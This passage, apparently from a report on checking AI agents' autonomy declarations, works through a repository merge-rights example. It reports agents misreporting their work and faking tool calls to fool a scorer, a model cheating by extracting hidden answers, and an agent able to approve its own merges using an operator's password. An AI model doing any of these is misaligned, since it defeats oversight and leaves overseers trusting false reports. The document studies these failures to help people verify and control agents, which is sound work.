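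Yang and colleagues classified the errors in 339 claims from cases where the agent had conceded a mistake after a user challenged it. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, and only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action had taken place. This is mildly encouraging for the maintainers, since "a person approved this version" is a claim about an event rather than about quality. But the figure is a share of known errors, and users may notice broken software more quickly than a false account of events. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is less encouraging, because misstated actions made up 10.3% of the agent failures that users reported, and misstated tools or capabilities another 3.1%.

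Some completion reports may be closer to habit than to lying. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 coding sessions in which agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files. For 57.8% of those items, the agent ran no test or other check between editing the files and marking the item complete. An item marked complete without a check may still be finished, but the mark alone is not evidence that it is.

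Training could produce such habits. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only a convincing final report may reward a claim of completion as much as the work. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. If this is right, an agent might learn to end every pull request with "ready for your review" whether or not it has a reviewer.

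### Telling the sources of error apart

A false answer does not show what caused it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, includes cases where an agent reported success after making no progress. The agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may have reported success as its default way to stop. The researchers could not tell which from its behaviour. To find out, someone would have to change one condition at a time and see whether the answer changes too.

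| Possible source | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Put the true approval setting in the context | The answer becomes correct |
| Operator's prompt | Remove or reverse the sentence about supervision | The answer changes with it |
| Answer learned in training | Vary both the facts and the prompt | The answer stays the same |
| Strategic misstatement | Keep the facts and vary what each answer would gain the agent | The answer moves towards whatever brings more access |

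Strategic misstatement is the hardest to establish. A model may give gatekeepers favourable answers because training rewarded pleasing replies, without any plan to obtain access. Tampering with evidence is a better sign, because it takes separate steps that a stock phrase does not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts clearly contained faked tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues report. The agents had expected a scorer to inspect those transcripts. This is much stronger evidence of strategy than a false "Done", although it concerns an unusual test and not a question about supervision. (Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which complicates any experiment of this kind.)

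### An experiment on autonomy reports

No published study seems to have varied how closely people supervised an agent and then scored the agent's own account of that supervision. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) comes fairly close. Its models wrote a sentence and then judged their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. The researchers compared each judgement with that of a different model shown the same prompt and sentence. An operator can choose either a temperature or an approval setting without mentioning it in the prompt, but only temperature directly affects the text that the model writes.

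A direct test could run many copies of the repository agent on the same issues, with the same prompt and tools. In half the runs, a person would read and approve the final version of each change, and in the other half a rule would approve it. The agent would get the same "approved" message either way. It would then have to say whether a person had approved its last change, answering "yes", "no" or "I can't tell".

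Suppose a model never chooses "I can't tell" and answers "yes" with probability *p*. Its context is the same in both halves, so *p* is too. It is right with probability *p* when a person approved and 1 − *p* when a rule did, which gives an overall accuracy of

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

No model can do better than chance here on average, however honest or capable it is. The useful measure is how often it answers "I can't tell", the only answer its context supports. Accuracy clearly above one half would mean that information had leaked, most likely through timing, so the experimenters would need to delay the automatic approvals to take as long as the human ones.

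Further rounds could make the changes in the table above. The experimenters might put the true setting in a file the agent can open, add a sentence to the prompt that contradicts the file, or announce that supervised agents will receive merge rights. They should word the question in several ways, because wording mattered so much in *RealityTest*. A second model should also read each context and answer on the agent's behalf. If it were as accurate as the agent, the agent would have no special knowledge of its own autonomy.

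The scoring also needs an accurate record of what the people did. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that users log their involvement or keep a diary during evaluations. A diary would work here if participants admitted when they had only skimmed a change. Judging by the persona studies, the agent's answers would probably follow the prompt even where the configuration file contradicted it, but no one has run this test yet.

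### Using the answer anyway

The maintainers can still learn something by asking the agent how it knows. If it cites its instructions, they learn where the claim came from, and if it cites an approval with a name and a date, they can look it up. Repeating the question is less useful. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of agents reporting on their progress, found that a direct question often recovered a report the agent had left out but did not correct a wrong one. The agents in Yang and colleagues' cases did back down when users challenged them, but the researchers selected cases where this happened, so the cases don't show how often a challenge works.

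An answer that counts against the agent deserves more weight. Operators seeking merge rights have little reason to tell an agent in its prompt that nobody checks its work, and a habit of favourable reporting would not lead the agent to say so. The agent could still be wrong if its operator reads everything without leaving a trace, but the worst result of believing it would be an unnecessary review.

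A favourable answer is most useful as a record, so the maintainers should save the exact question, the reply and the date, and the model's name if they can get it. If the agent said that a person approves every final version, a later change without an approval would contradict that statement. The maintainers could then withdraw access without having to work out whether the agent, the prompt or the operator was at fault.

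Checking the answer any sooner requires the agent's session records. Yang and colleagues built an automated detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims in work reports by comparing each report with its session record. The repository agent's records are on the operator's computer. Until he shares them, the maintainers should enter the agent's answer in their table as declared, and shouldn't count it as separate confirmation if it only repeats what the operator wrote in the prompt.

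## Reading what operators and developers declare

The maintainers now have two statements about the repository agent, the box ticked on their form and the agent's reply to their question. Both may come from the operator, since he filled in the form and wrote the agent's prompt. He wants merge rights, and "operator-directed" is the answer most likely to get them. The answer may still be true, but the maintainers should take his incentive into account.

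### Motives and mistakes

People who want access, or want to avoid a strict rule, benefit from declaring a low autonomy level. If a project reviews autonomous agents more closely than supervised ones, an operator can escape the closer review by claiming to supervise. Sellers usually benefit from declaring a high level, because customers pay for work they no longer have to do. Attention is another reason to overstate autonomy. Staufer and colleagues say that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has helped drive interest in agents to new heights, and much of that interest would disappear if readers thought people were writing the posts.

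One company can have both motives. A start-up might tell investors that its agent runs by itself and tell a website that an employee watches every step.

Many wrong declarations are honest. The repository agent's operator filled in the form before he switched on automatic approval, and he got no reminder to update it. The declarer and the relying party may also be grading different things, since developers tend to describe an agent's design and relying parties care about how it is used. Tesla's driver-assistance software, for example, is Level 2 on the SAE driving scale, so a driver must supervise it at all times. Yet some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Both can be true because the level describes the driver's duty, however often the software drives. Other road users would want to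 know how closely those owners watch the road, which neither the level nor the percentage measures.

### When a false declaration pays

Suppose a false level is worth *G* to the person declaring it. Someone catches the falsehood with probability *q*, and being caught costs the declarer a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *qF*, so misdeclaring pays whenever

*G* > *qF*.

With *G* = 10 and *F* = 100, in the same unit, a false declaration is worth making until the chance of detection, *q*, reaches 10%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 1%. But if nobody checks the form, *q* is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty, even if the stated penalty is severe.

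The probability *q* is the chance that anyone checks a form multiplied by the chance that a check exposes a false answer. If the maintainers checked one form in five and caught half of the false answers on those forms, *q* would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, the break-even point in the example. The actual figure would probably be lower, because the approval setting is on the operator's computer.

The condition assumes that the declarer keeps the gain even when caught. If the relying party can take it back, the declarer gains only by escaping detection, so misdeclaring is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*G* > *qF*. The threshold is then *G*/(*G* + *F*), or about 9.1% in the example. The change hardly matters with a penalty that large, but with *F* = 10, taking back the gain lowers the threshold from 100% to 50%.

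The maintainers are closer to this second case. They can't fine anyone, and an operator whose account they ban can open another under a new name. Withdrawing merge rights quickly may be the strongest deterrent they have.

Penalties also do little about honest mistakes, because someone who has forgotten a setting isn't deciding whether to lie. Heavy penalties might put off careful operators who worry about forgetting an update. Asking everyone to renew the declaration each month would catch more of these mistakes.

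### Nate and the missing automation

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission filed a parallel action (Holland & Knight, 2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The account below comes from the prosecutors, and he is presumed innocent.

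Nate offered to finish a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. The app's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Nate's CEO, Albert Saniger, told investors that it could do this "without human intervention", except in certain "edge cases". The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York alleges in its announcement *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. He raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims.

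When investors asked about automation before investing, Saniger allegedly repeated his claim, which gave them no new evidence. The company had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate, a nearly direct measure of exercised autonomy. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret, sometimes saying the data was a trade secret. Companies do have real trade secrets, but an investor could have made the money conditional on seeing the dashboard, and a refusal would have been a good reason to hesitate.

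Customers could not easily tell whether software or a contractor had placed an order, because the sneakers arrived either way. According to Fortune (2025), the technology news site The Information reported in 2022 that Nate was using human labour, but the charges came about three years later. An operation that depends on hundreds of contractors is hard to hide for ever, so *q* may have risen with time, but by then the investors had already paid.

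Overstating autonomy can harm customers as well as investors, because it hides human involvement. If the allegations are true, contractors presumably handled billing details that customers thought only software would process. A relying party therefore has reason to check declarations of high autonomy too, particularly when the work involves private data.

### Tesla's Level 2 classification

Tesla's dealings with California are the best-documented case of alleged understatement. After a public-records request, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, released records of its discussions with Tesla in May 2021. The discussions were about City Streets, a feature of Tesla's Full Self-Driving package that handles ordinary urban roads.

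California DMV (2021) includes notes of a call on 9 March 2021, in which Tesla's staff described the software as "firmly in L2". DMV officials asked about a tweet in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted Level 5 by the end of the year. CJ Moore of Tesla replied that the prediction did not match engineering reality. He said the cars would have to drive something like one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach higher levels. The pilot's cars had driven about 153,000 miles in total. The following month, the DMV wrote to Tesla to record the company's commitment to seek the necessary permits if it developed features at Level 3 or above.

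Tesla had good grounds for choosing Level 2, because the software's limitations meant the car needed an attentive driver. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla's letter of November 2020 listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. Tesla added in December that the feature would still be Level 2 after its full release, and that it expected the functions to stay largely unchanged. Electrek pointed out that this seemed to contradict Musk, who was promising a Level 5 system.

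Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar and fellow at Stanford Law School, made the case against Tesla in *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022). He distinguishes a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agrees that Tesla's software was functionally driver assistance. But California's testing rules provide for a person to sit behind the wheel and supervise an unfinished autonomous system. If that supervision were enough to make the car non-autonomous, the rules for testing with a driver would apply to nothing. Under later versions of the SAE standard, too, a feature does not count as driver assistance merely because road tests require a supervising driver, although the version cited in California's rules did not yet include this point.

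The dispute therefore depends on what Tesla was testing. If Tesla's letters described its plans correctly, City Streets was a late-stage Level 2 product. If Musk described them correctly, the cars were prototypes of an autonomous vehicle, and Smith's argument is strong. The DMV at first thought it didn't need to regulate the software, but it later began "revisiting" that opinion, as Hawkins reports in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos*. The records show that the Level 2 classification benefited Tesla, but they don't establish that Tesla misdeclared the level.

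The classification still has practical effects. The California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees ride services, counts only Level 3 and above as autonomous. Tesla can therefore carry paying passengers there under the same kind of permit as limousine companies, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. Its competitors Waymo and Zoox must report miles driven, stoppages and remote interventions. Tesla has opposed extending these duties to Level 2 systems, calling them burdensome, while saying its technology could improve safety. But Tesla can't claim the official status of an autonomous service. Armenio's *Tesla Cybercab faces a setback* cites a Reuters report that Tesla has documented only 562 autonomous test miles with California since 2016, and none since 2019.

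A low declaration can thus reduce the evidence available for checking it. The maintainers would create the same problem if they asked for approval records only from agents whose operators ticked "mostly autonomous". An operator who ticked "operator-directed" would not have to provide the records that might show his answer was false. In the incentive condition, his answer would lower *q* as well as earn him *G*.

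Tesla declared its software to be Level 2 in letters to the California DMV, but its advertising overstated the software's autonomy to buyers. From May 2021 the company advertised "Full Self-Driving Capability" and said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the DMV ruled that this name and "Autopilot" were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

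An administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla dropped the word from its California marketing and kept both licences, according to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*. Anyone could read the advertisements, so the problem was easy to detect, but the state's penalty amounted to little more than a change of wording and came more than four years after the advertising began.

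*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now calls its driving software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but still calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

Comparing what an operator or developer tells different audiences is an easy check that requires no access to the system. The maintainers could look at the operator's own website and posts. If he has told his followers that the agent "runs itself" but told the maintainers otherwise, he has a discrepancy to explain. The mismatch wouldn't show which description is right, because he may have been boasting to his followers.

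### Levels read from public documents

Prosecutors and public-records requests expose very few declarations, so for most products outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, did this systematically.

The Index includes 30 of the 95 products it considered. Each had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering. It also had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and reach at least L2 on Feng and colleagues' user-role scale. The Index equates L2 with doing most tasks independently, which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. These requirements exclude the least autonomous products, so the Index can't show how autonomous AI products are in general.

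The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety. Seven of them annotated the agents, each handling particular categories of fields across all the agents. They read documentation, websites, published papers and governance documents, watched demonstrations and, where they could, opened accounts to look at the interface. They assigned autonomy levels by matching the user's role described in these materials to the five roles on the scale. They did not test the agents' behaviour experimentally, and for open-source agents they relied on the documentation without analysing the code. For platforms where customers build their own agents, they graded the most capable version a customer could readily set up.

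At least one other annotator reviewed each entry. The reviews left discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%), which the researchers settled by discussion. This low rate is weak evidence that annotators agree on autonomy levels, because the fields include plain facts such as the developer's name, and because it is easier to agree with an existing entry than to arrive at the same level separately.

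The levels differed by type of product:

| Type of agent | Number | Usual levels | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | Sends a request; the agent carries out one set of actions and waits for the next |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | Starts the task and has little chance to step in before it ends |
| Enterprise agents, during design | 13 | L1–L2 | Chooses the triggers, actions and limits |
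| Enterprise agents, once deployed | The same 13 | L3–L5 | May do nothing; a new email or a database change can start the agent |

These ranges are summaries, and individual products don't always fit them. The L1–L3 range for chat is based on three general assistants (Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT). Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at L2–L4 and Claude Code at L1–L4, though both are in the same category. Assigning products to categories also involves some judgement. The paper discusses Browser Use as a browser agent, while the AI Agent Index website lists it under enterprise.

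The most useful result for anyone reading a declaration is that an agent's autonomy level can differ between design and deployment. On an enterprise platform, an employee may choose every step of a workflow and then leave it to run whenever an email arrives. It could be true both for the employee to describe the work as closely directed and for someone who receives the agent's messages to say that nobody was involved. HubSpot's Breeze agents range from L1 to L3 during design and reach L5 in deployment, although they require approval by default. A form with a field for "the agent's level" leaves the operator to decide which stage to describe.

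### Missing information and silent developers

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Safety information was missing far more often, with 135 of 240 fields empty. Enterprise agents lacked 66% of the safety information, browser agents 60%, and chat agents, which usually have the least autonomy, 44%. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

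A feature may exist even if its field is empty. The annotators wrote "None found" when they could find no public information about a feature and "None" when they had confirmed that it did not exist. Four agents, for instance, can run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them, though their developers may have built one and never described it. Either way, a relying party can't count on a control that it doesn't know about.

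The researchers also wrote to each developer on 12 December 2025, inviting corrections to the entries by 11 January 2026. Only 23% had responded in any form by publication, and the developers of just four of the 30 agents made substantive comments. The Christmas and New Year holidays probably reduced the response. Most of the levels in the Index are therefore outsiders' readings that the developers have neither confirmed nor disputed.

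Of the 30 agents, 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are automated. Enterprise platforms generally leave this duty to the businesses that deploy the agents. For seven agents, the developers publish the stable software name and range of network addresses that a website would need to recognise the agent. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

### What a documented level can show

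Documentation is best at showing what a product allows. The Index rates Claude Code L1 to L4 because plan mode works much like a simple chatbot, while the automatic approval described earlier takes the agent up to L4. A relying party can't tell from this range which mode an operator has switched on, and for a single deployment it rules out only one of the scale's five levels.

Companies' published descriptions of their software can also differ from what the software does. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites. Staufer and colleagues cite findings by the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers (programs that collect web pages) with generic names that let them avoid blocks. Anthropic states that its crawlers respect websites' instructions about what they may visit, but some site operators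 have reported that the crawlers appeared to ignore these instructions, at least until new ones took effect. The Index could record these conflicts only because other people had observed the software in use.

A relying party should also consider who wrote a document and for whom. A company may exaggerate to attract customers when its product page promises work "without human intervention", as Nate allegedly did in its pitch to investors. A statement that a person reviews everything deserves more suspicion on an access form, because it helps the applicant. Technical instructions for turning off approval are better evidence than either, because customers would soon complain if they didn't work. The instructions need a date, because a software update can add a new mode at any time. The Index, for example, describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

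For the repository agent, the maintainers could read how approval works in the manual for the software it runs on. They might find that an operator can approve each merge or let the software approve all of them. They would then know that "operator-directed" is one possible setting and that the design doesn't guarantee it. They could enter the range of settings in their table as documented and keep the operator's tick as declared. To learn which setting he uses, they would have to see the agent's configuration.

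## Checking the agent before deployment

If the operator shows the maintainers the agent's code, including its configuration file, and lends them a copy of the agent to test, they can check his declaration before they grant merge rights. The code shows what the agent may do without a person, and tests show what it does when a person is absent, answers slowly or says no.

### Grading an agent from its code

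In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) graded agents by reading their source code without running them. This costs less than running tests and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage while it runs. They looked at the orchestration code, the part of the scaffolding that decides what the model does next and when to consult a person. All the agents used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, so the raters could look for the same settings in each.

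The method grades five attributes. Actions and environment describe the impact an agent could have, while orchestration, human in the loop and observability describe how people oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Free access to the internet and the host computer |
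| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible sequence with a limit on its length | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most grades depend on one or two settings. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input gives an agent the lower grade if it is "always", the middle grade if it is "terminate" and the higher grade if it is "never". For orchestration, an agent gets the middle grade if the limit on rounds of conversation is more than one, and the higher grade if there is no limit. The raters assume that an agent can run code unless its developer has switched this off.

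These settings can be misleading. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. An application can also contain one agent that talks to the user and others that never consult anyone. Dream Team and GraphRAG, two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues graded, work this way. The published rules give such applications the middle grade, but the final scores are "lower" for GraphRAG and "higher" for Dream Team.

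### How far the raters agreed

Three researchers graded ten applications and then settled on a consensus. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the proportion of rater pairs that gave an application the same grade. *P*ₑ is the proportion that would match if the raters assigned grades at random in the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The raters' overall kappa was 0.64, which a common convention calls "substantial", but agreement varied by attribute.

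| Attribute | Applications graded lower / middle / higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |

Raters may have agreed on actions about as often as on orchestration, despite the kappa of 0.30 for actions. Eight of the ten applications got the same actions grade, so raters would often match by chance. If each rater used the grades in the same proportions as the consensus, *P*ₑ for actions is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to matching grades in about 78% of pairs. The same calculation for orchestration gives about 80%. The low kappa does suggest that the raters had trouble agreeing on which agents were the exceptions, and a relying party needs to know which agents those are.

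Cihon and colleagues give some reasons why checking an agent is difficult. Developers can give an agent new actions by writing their own tools or adding another framework, and a rater who searches for AutoGen's settings may miss these actions. An agent inside a container may still affect other systems by sending them requests. Logs help a developer find faults, but an ordinary user may learn nothing from them.

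The paper's text and its table of scores seem inconsistent on observability. According to the text, no system received "lower" scores, but the table lists five under "lower" and none under "higher". The table is probably right, because the paper's explanation for the result is that open-source developers value transparency and therefore keep logs, which would account for a lack of systems without logs.

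Ten applications built on one framework are a small sample, and Cihon and colleagues call the study a pilot. They hope to extend it to all open-source AutoGen applications, with AI systems helping to grade them.

### The repository agent's grades

Suppose the repository agent runs on AutoGen, and its files show that it keeps logs and stops each run after a set number of steps. The maintainers could grade it as follows.

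| Attribute | Original settings | Automatic approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Higher | Higher | It writes and runs its own code |
| Environment | Middle | Middle | It runs code in a container but can reach the internet |
| Orchestration | Middle | Middle | Each run has a step limit |
| Human in the loop | Middle | Higher | It first needed approval to merge, and now needs none |
| Observability | Middle | Middle | It keeps logs but has no dashboard |

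Switching on automatic approval changes only one of the five grades, but it is the one the operator's tick described. If he instead let the agent run code outside its container, the environment grade would rise to "higher". The agent could then damage his computer, although he would supervise it exactly as before. The maintainers should keep the five grades separate, as Cihon and colleagues do, because an average would treat these two changes as equal.

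The middle grade for the original settings is a judgement call. AutoGen's three values describe how often an agent consults a person, but the operator approved only one kind of action. Cihon and colleagues similarly ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval. The note "asks before merging" is more useful to the maintainers than the grade "middle".

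A configuration file can show what the operator has allowed, but not whether he reads what he approves. He could also override the file when he starts the agent, or run different code, and ruling out either requires cryptographic proof. If he refuses to share his configuration, the framework's defaults are a rough guide to his settings. Most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's defaults, but Composio consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container.

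### Tests with a standby user

Code inspection cannot show how an agent and its user work together, as Feng and colleagues object in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent may have permission to ask for help and never use it, or it may ask so often that its user ends up doing the work. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help while the agent attempts a set of tasks. The user can be a person or another AI agent. The procedure finds the least help with which the agent succeeds:

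1. Choose the tasks and a success threshold, *T*.
2. Run the agent without a user. If it reaches *T*, grade it L5, the level at which the user only observes.
3. If it falls short, run it again with the kinds of help that belong to L4, such as approvals and rejections. Log each time the user steps in.
4. If it still falls short, allow the help that belongs to L3, then L2, then L1, until it reaches *T*.
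5. Use the logs from the successful round to assign the level.

Suppose the maintainers give the repository agent 50 old issues for which they already know a correct fix, and set *T* at 80%. These invented results would put it at L3:

| Round | Help allowed | Issues fixed | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 (62%) | No |
| 2 | Approvals, rejections and passwords (L4) | 37 (74%) | No |
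| 3 | Feedback and requests for changes (L3) | 42 (84%) | Yes |

The three rounds take 150 runs. Feng and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to be. If the maintainers had started at L3, the agent would have passed there and failed at L4, and they would have stopped after 100 runs.

The level depends heavily on the threshold. The same agent would be L4 with *T* at 70% and L5 with *T* at 60%. Luck also matters, because 42 successes in 50 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 71% to 92%. An evaluator therefore has to publish *T*, the tasks and the number of runs along with the level. The standby user's skill also affects the level, since an expert's feedback may help an agent complete tasks that it would fail with a beginner's.

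More fundamentally, the procedure measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much freedom its operator gives it. Suppose a better version of the repository agent fixes 45 of the 50 issues alone. It passes the 80% threshold in the first round, so the evaluator grades it L5 and stops. But its operator may still require a person to approve every merge. Feng and colleagues argue that a capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user, yet an evaluator using their test would grade such an agent as fully autonomous.

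If the evaluator left the approval requirement on during the first round, the agent would fail at its first merge because nobody would be there to approve it. It would pass once a user could click "approve", so it would be correctly rated L4. However, the published procedure does not say whether to keep the deployed settings, and it describes the first round as a test of the agent's "fully autonomous capabilities", so two evaluators could both follow it faithfully and assign ratings one level apart.

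The error is more dangerous for a weak agent. Suppose an agent fixes only 10 of the 50 issues alone and reaches 80% only when a person directs every step. The test would grade it L1, the lowest level. If its operator has turned on automatic approval, the agent will merge its bad fixes without anyone checking them, even though the maintainers have a certificate of low autonomy for it.

The test is still useful if the maintainers treat its result as a requirement. An agent that needs L3 help to do acceptable work should get at least that much help in use. The maintainers can compare this requirement with the approval setting, and if the agent will get much less help than it needs, they have a good reason to refuse it merge rights.

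### The time horizon and what it leaves out

Operators may also cite the well-known time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which sound like a measure of autonomy. A time horizon is how long a task can be before an AI agent is likely to fail at it. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

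An agent's two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task it can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR rejects the second reading in its FAQ and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon would be the same whether the agent finished the task in twenty minutes or ran unattended for a week on a long series of easy tasks.

The horizon also doesn't depend on the operator's settings. If two people run identical copies of the repository agent, and one approves every merge while the other approves none, METR's measurement is the same for both. The horizon measures capability, which helps a relying party judge how much an unsupervised agent might accomplish, but it doesn't show whether anyone is supervising the agent.

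Even as a measure of capability, the horizon has become less reliable for the strongest models. In a note on its limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved too many of them for the test to distinguish between those models. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

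Cheating also made evaluation harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating attempts. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run on the same standard scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. An assisted evaluation would have the same weakness, because an agent that finds the answers could reach *T* alone and earn L5 without being able to do the work.

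METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks may make it possible to rank strong models with this measure again, but they don't bring it closer to measuring supervision.

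### Autonomy cases and certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that developers argue for an autonomy level and that an independent body check the argument. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on the safety cases engineers write to show that a system is safe in a given setting. The case sets out what the agent must do, why the developer believes it will, the evidence, and the conditions under which the claim holds. The body then runs private tests. If the agent passes, the body issues the autonomy certificate described earlier. If it fails, the developer can revise the agent or the case and apply again.

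Feng and colleagues say that government institutes, non-profit organisations such as METR, or companies could issue the certificate. It would accompany the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents could read it. If a minor change to the agent makes renewal necessary, the review can be faster. A new tool for editing a database would need a fuller review, because it creates new, untested situations in which the agent should ask for approval.

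Renewal depends on somebody noticing and reporting a change. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) adds a maximum age to a similar certificate, so it expires even if nothing appears to have changed. An examiner could then ask whether the operator still reads what he approves, although the proposal does not require this.

A case for the repository agent at L4 might include the claim that it never merges a change unless a person has approved the final version. This claim, that the agent operates *at most* at L4, is much harder to support than the claim that it can work at L4. One successful run shows that the agent can wait for approval, but showing that it always will requires either a barrier that makes unapproved merges impossible or enough test runs to conclude that they are very unlikely.

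A barrier is the better evidence where one is available. For example, the maintainers can set the project's site to reject any merge from the agent's account unless the operator has approved it from his own account. They can test this by logging in as the agent and trying to merge an unapproved change. They should also try the other ways into the main branch, such as pushing a change directly.

The barrier works only if the agent can't use the operator's account. Feng and colleagues warn that L4 agents often hold their users' passwords. An agent with the operator's password could approve its own changes, and the site would record each approval as the operator's. The autonomy case therefore has to show where he keeps his credentials and what the agent can read.

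### How many clean runs are enough

Without a barrier, the case rests on the agent's behaviour in tests. Suppose the agent merges without approval with probability *p* on each run. The chance that *n* independent runs show no such departure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a departure, the upper bound on the departure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out any rate below 1%. At 1,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten departures daily. Lowering the bound to one departure a day would take about 3,000 runs without a departure. A single departure in the original 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6% and disprove the claim that the agent never departs.

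The repository agent starts only six times a day, so a 1% rate would mean about 22 unapproved merges a year. Whether the maintainers can accept that depends on what the merges contain. Even one change to the code that handles passwords might worry them, while 22 spelling corrections would not.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Repeating a task provides less information than testing a different one. If the maintainers run 30 issues ten times each, and the agent handles each issue the same way every time, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 30, and the bound is about 9.5%.

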